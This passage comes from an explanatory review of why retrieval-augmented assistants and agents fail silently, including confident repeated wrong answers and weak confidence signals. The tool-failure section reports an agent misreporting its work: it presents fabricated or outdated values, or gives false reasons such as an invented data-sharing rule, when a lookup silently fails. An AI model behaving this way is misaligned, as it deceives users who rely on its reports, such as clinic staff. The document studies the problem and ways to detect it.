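SleepGate's experiment raises the number of outdated values step by step, but it doesn't use an agent that writes and retrieves records. The studies that use such agents don't vary the number of conflicting records in this way. Luo and colleagues cite MemoryAgentBench, which tests how agents update facts, and RoboMME-Interference, which concerns robot memory under interference. A direct test would give an agent the same question with one, two, four, eight and more outdated records in its store, keep the total number of records fixed, and repeat each run many times. It would also need to track whether the current value was missing from the store, missing from the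 retrieved records, or retrieved but ignored, because the rate of each failure could follow a different curve as the number of outdated records grows.

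## Measurements of confidence and internal processing: whether the failure can be seen

Users can work around a failing system if they can tell its wrong answers from its right ones, but the available warning signs are unreliable. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) put each question to an ordinary RAG system five times and found that 59% of its wrong answers did not vary. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent reported tool failures accurately when the tool returned an error message, but misreported 19% of the failures that came without one. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal processing differs between right and wrong answers, but only someone with access to the model's internals can detect the difference.

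### Why a gradual decline can go unnoticed

Suppose outdated readings accumulate in the clinic's files and the assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, while its wrong answers look just like its right ones. A nurse checks ten answers a week against the paper files.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 | Chance that ten checks find no error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 80% | 20 | 11% |
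| 0% | 100 | 0% |

When the assistant is 95% accurate, a user who checks ten answers a week already finds at least one error in about four weeks out of ten, so she learns little from one more bad week. If the assistant failed completely, her first check would reveal it. A gradual decline can therefore do more harm than a sudden one, because people keep relying on the system.

In one of the changing-values tests, models gave no sign of uncertainty in more than 97% of their errors, so a user could not have relied on such signs to choose which answers to check first. Average uncertainty rose as researchers added hard distractors, but a higher average doesn't show which answers are wrong.

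Researchers use AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model chooses its words partly at random, so if it wavers between two blood-pressure readings, it should sometimes give one and sometimes the other. Julka drew five answers per question from GPT-4o-mini, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups:

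$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{5}\log\frac{n_k}{5},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$. Five matching answers give 0, a split of four to one gives 0.50, and a split of three to two gives 0.67. A "silent error" in this study is a wrong answer with an entropy of 0 and no measurable variation in wording either.

A model can give five matching answers even when it is uncertain. If each sample has a 0.7 probability of being 141/88, all five will be 141/88 with a probability of $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so about one such error in six would look unanimous by chance. With 20 samples, the probability falls to less than one in a thousand.

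Julka compared a dense retriever with a system that turns the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities linked by their relations. The graph system starts from the entities in the question and follows the links, with dense retrieval as a fallback. In a stress test, Julka switched off the fallback and several other aids.

| Retrieval system | Wrong answers | Silent errors | Same meaning in all five | At most one of five differs |
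|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 280 | 59% | 67% | 84% |
| Graph with fallback | 339 | 42% | 52% | 69% |
| Graph, stress test | 211 | 84% | 88% | 92% |

The rates varied widely between question sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia, 79% of the dense system's errors and 55% of the graph system's were silent. On the clinical set RealMedQA, the rates were 9% and 8%, but these are based on just 11 and 12 errors.

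In a further check, Julka drew 20 samples per question from the dense system on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 68% of the wrong answers still did not vary. If the model had favoured each wrong answer with a probability of 0.9, about 59% would have been unanimous over five samples but only 12% over 20, so luck explains little of the agreement. However, the check used only 100 questions, and Julka does not say how many the system got wrong. At the main run's error rate, about 29 answers would be wrong, so the true share could be between roughly 50% and 80%.

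Disagreement between repeated answers is still a useful warning. In the graph system with fallback, the variation between answers had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the question set. Users have more reason to distrust an answer that changes when they repeat the question than to trust one that stays the same.

### Why wrong answers agree

Repeated sampling varies the model's wording but often not the documents it is given. If the retriever returns the March note every time and never the June one, all five samples will probably give 141/88. Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. In one example, the question was which pharaoh an Egyptian temple honours. The correct answer was Seti I, but the retriever kept returning documents about Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the model named him in all five samples.

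The same thing can happen when the search finds nothing and the model falls back on parametric knowledge. This accounted for all 48 silent errors in the clinical stress test. In the ordinary graph system, by contrast, Julka had search records for 89 of the 141 silent errors, and the search had found something in all 89.

The evidence that lock-in causes the agreement is limited, and Julka treats the silent-error rates as an upper bound on how common lock-in is. In one run with 74 wrong answers, the answers whose passages overlapped more between samples varied less, but the correlation was weak (-0.24). When Julka made the choice of passages more random in the clinical stress test, the number of silent errors stayed at 24, but the search had found no passages to vary in any of those cases.

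*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) proposes varying the search query, the documents and the model's reasoning, and comparing the resulting answers. In the clinic, a rephrased query might retrieve the June note and expose a disagreement. Rephrasing would not help if the file's only June record were the copy with 182/82.

### Checking the answer against the documents

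Julka added two checks that do not depend on agreement. A second model judged whether the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, and a program measured how well the knowledge graph connected the answer to the question. At least one of these checks flagged 134 of the graph system's 141 silent errors.

The checks also flagged correct answers, which makes this result less impressive. The published counts imply that the graph check flagged at least 61% of them. Answers with very weak or no graph support were wrong 34% of the time, barely more than the 30% for all answers.

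A stricter rule accepted an answer only if it varied little and passed both checks. It accepted 86 of 1,117 answers, so a user would still have to check about 12 in 13. Of the accepted answers, 79 (91.9%) were right. On the clinical set, all 48 accepted answers were right, but Julka had tuned the graph check on that set and an automated judge marked the answers. On the other sets, 31 of 38 were right.

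### Asking the model how sure it is

GPT-4o-mini's stated probability that its answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.69 across Julka's question sets, but only 0.49 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It worked best in the clinical stress test, with an AUROC of 0.89. Agreement was misleading there, with an AUROC of 0.23, because the wrong answers varied less than the right ones. A model's stated probability may therefore help identify a guess even when the model repeats the same guess every time.

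Self-assessment is less reliable on difficult questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's confidence before it received any documents, to see whether low confidence could be used to trigger a search. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 on standard medical exam questions, where documents raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. The AUROC was 0.506 on specialist questions, where documents raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. Agreement between five samples was little better, with an AUROC of 0.522 on a subset of 200 specialist questions.

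Larger models did not solve the problem. When She and colleagues asked five of them to rate their own certainty on the specialist questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. None of these tests involved conflicting or outdated documents, so they show only that confidence can be unreliable on the questions where a model most needs help.

Models do better when the documents are plainly useless. In the 30-question test in *I Don't Know* (2026), systems based on a GPT model declined to answer in 114 of 120 cases when all the passages were irrelevant, and systems based on a Mistral model declined in all 120. Incomplete passages were harder to recognise. The basic GPT system answered confidently 22 times out of 30 with relevant passages and 19 with incomplete ones. Adding a self-check cut the confident answers to 12 and 6 respectively, so the system also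 became more hesitant when it had the information it needed.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

An agent often gets its documents through a tool, such as a program that looks up patient records. Sethi and colleagues tested what happens when the tool runs but doesn't return the requested value. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result, from fictional systems. They forced the agent to call the tool and returned an unusable result every time. Their main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool could handle according to its description.

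Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the agent, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro classified its responses. The researchers counted a response as honest if it said the lookup had failed, and as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering, such as a rule against sharing the data. The table shows results for a typical operator's instructions, which told the agent to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

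| What the tool returned | Status shown to the agent | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| Nothing | OK | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 14.1%. It fell to 10.2% when the researchers removed the instruction to rely on the tool's value, so that instruction was not the main cause.

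They also used the instructions that ship with three packages for building agents. The rates were 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI, although the last two come from a simpler procedure and are not directly comparable with the rest. None of the nine packages they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

Not all of these responses would fool a user. Repeating the tool's output counts as presenting a value, so "the blood pressure is [REDACTED]" is dishonest by this definition, but a nurse would notice the problem at once. Without the redacted and unreadable results, the rate for failures marked OK is 11%. The outdated values are the most worrying for the clinic because an old reading looks like any other. Only one response in 5,111 gave a value together with a warning.

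### A status line as a warning

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding an instruction that required the agent to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer. Instructions that only told the agent to verify the tool's result reduced the rate less, to 4.5% and 6.5%. They conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status line also worked with the shipped instructions, though less completely. In CrewAI, for example, it lowered the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas reserved for testing.

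A simple program can read the line and alert the user. When the agent wrote FAILED, the text below it was an honest report in at least 99.7% of cases. When the agent omitted the line, it fabricated a value almost half the time, so a missing line is also a reason for caution.

However, the tool failed in every trial, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and the study doesn't show how often agents would write FAILED when the tool works. The instruction also lists several kinds of failure, such as empty or unreadable results, but not outdated values. Even so, only six of the 688 responses were still dishonest, so at most 7% of the cases with outdated values can still have gone wrong. But an agent that retrieves only the March note may have no reason to write FAILED, because the note is a valid record and doesn't mention the June reading.

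### Tracing the route to an answer

An attribution graph is a map of which parts of the text contributed to an answer and by what route. Guo and colleagues (not the group that tested changing values) built such graphs for Llama-3-8B in four steps:

1. They ran the model on a question with its documents and recorded where every attention head attended.
2. They replaced the parts of the model that process each token separately with stand-ins called transcoders. A transcoder approximates the original calculation using a small number of active features, which are easier to follow.
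3. They held the attention weights at their recorded values. The effects of the features then simply add up, so the score of an answer splits into separate contributions.
4. They summed the contributions for each pair of tokens and drew an arrow from one token to the other, weighted by the total.

For the answer 128/82, a graph might trace most of the score to the June note. One route could run from the note's date, through the words "the latest reading is from June" in the chain of thought, to the answer. If the model wrongly answered 141/88, the route might run directly from the number in the March note to the answer.

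The researchers compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of questions that require combining facts. Graphs of right answers had longer routes and more connections, with contributions spread over many tokens. Graphs of wrong answers were shallower and more fragmented, and often depended heavily on a few tokens. Right answers also involved more activity in the model's middle layers, where it typically combines information from different tokens. Qwen3-8B showed similar differences.

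In another test, 667 questions came with both helpful and unhelpful passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the flow stayed within the question, especially in the early layers. When it was wrong, more of it went directly from the question to words in the answer that matched the documents. The researchers interpret this as the model relying on a superficial match before working out what the question requires.

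### Detecting and correcting errors from the inside

Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise wrong answers from their graphs. For each question set, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and another 500 for testing, half of them from wrong answers. For comparison, they asked Llama whether its own answer was correct. On average, the network was 11.53% more accurate than Llama's own judgement. This may be a relative improvement rather than a gain in percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a 5.1-point rise as 9%.

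The detector needs several hundred answers already marked right or wrong, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of questions. They did not compare it with agreement between samples or with simpler clues such as the length of the reasoning. Errors are rarer in most real systems than in a balanced test. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, a detector that catches 75% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 25% of right ones will flag about 30, of which only 7 or 8 are errors.

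The researchers also tried to correct the errors by changing the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they increased attention within the question by 50% and halved attention to the documents. In the later layers, they increased the question's influence on the answer by 50%. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. Sharpening all attention equally had lowered accuracy in the long-context tests, so it seems to matter which weights are changed.

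In one example, the model first replied that the documents did not mention a date, then gave the right date with the changed weights. The same change could also turn an honest refusal into a wrong answer. The researchers do not report how often that happened, so the gain in accuracy could come with more silent failures.

### What the graphs establish about causes

An attribution graph describes how information reached the answer, given where the model attended. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended more to the March note than to the June one. Yet according to the theory of attention margins, the interference arises from competition for attention. The transcoders also only approximate the model, so a route through them may not match the route in the original.

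The contrast between deep and shallow graphs is also only correlational. Wrong answers may come from harder questions or from shorter chains of thought, which have fewer tokens for a route to pass through. The researchers balanced the number of right and wrong answers but did not match them for question difficulty or chain-of-thought length.

The attention-weight experiment provides stronger evidence because changing the weights changed the answers. This shows that attention to the question and the documents affects accuracy, but not that shallow routes cause errors. The researchers made all three changes together and do not report whether the routes became deeper. They also tested the changes on the same 667 questions they had used to devise them. A better test would use new questions and compare these changes with equally large changes to randomly chosen weights.

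### From tests to systems in use

These studies measured how systems behave in tests, not how often silent failures reach users. Julka describes stable wrong answers as a recognised risk in deployed RAG systems but counts them only on benchmark questions. Sethi and colleagues used instructions from shipped products, but they simulated the tools and chose the tools' failures.

The rates could be higher or lower in a real clinic. Julka's systems searched small collections, and the share of gold passages among the top ten results fell from 100% to 55% when the number of candidate passages grew from 10 to 2,489. A larger archive could therefore cause more retrieval misses. But many real questions are simpler than benchmark questions that require combining several facts.

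Complaints and error logs would probably underestimate the problem, because they include a silent failure only if someone notices it. To measure the rate, a clinic would have to check a random sample of all answers against its files. If it also recorded how many outdated or conflicting notes each patient's file contained, it could see whether silent failures become more common as the interference load rises.
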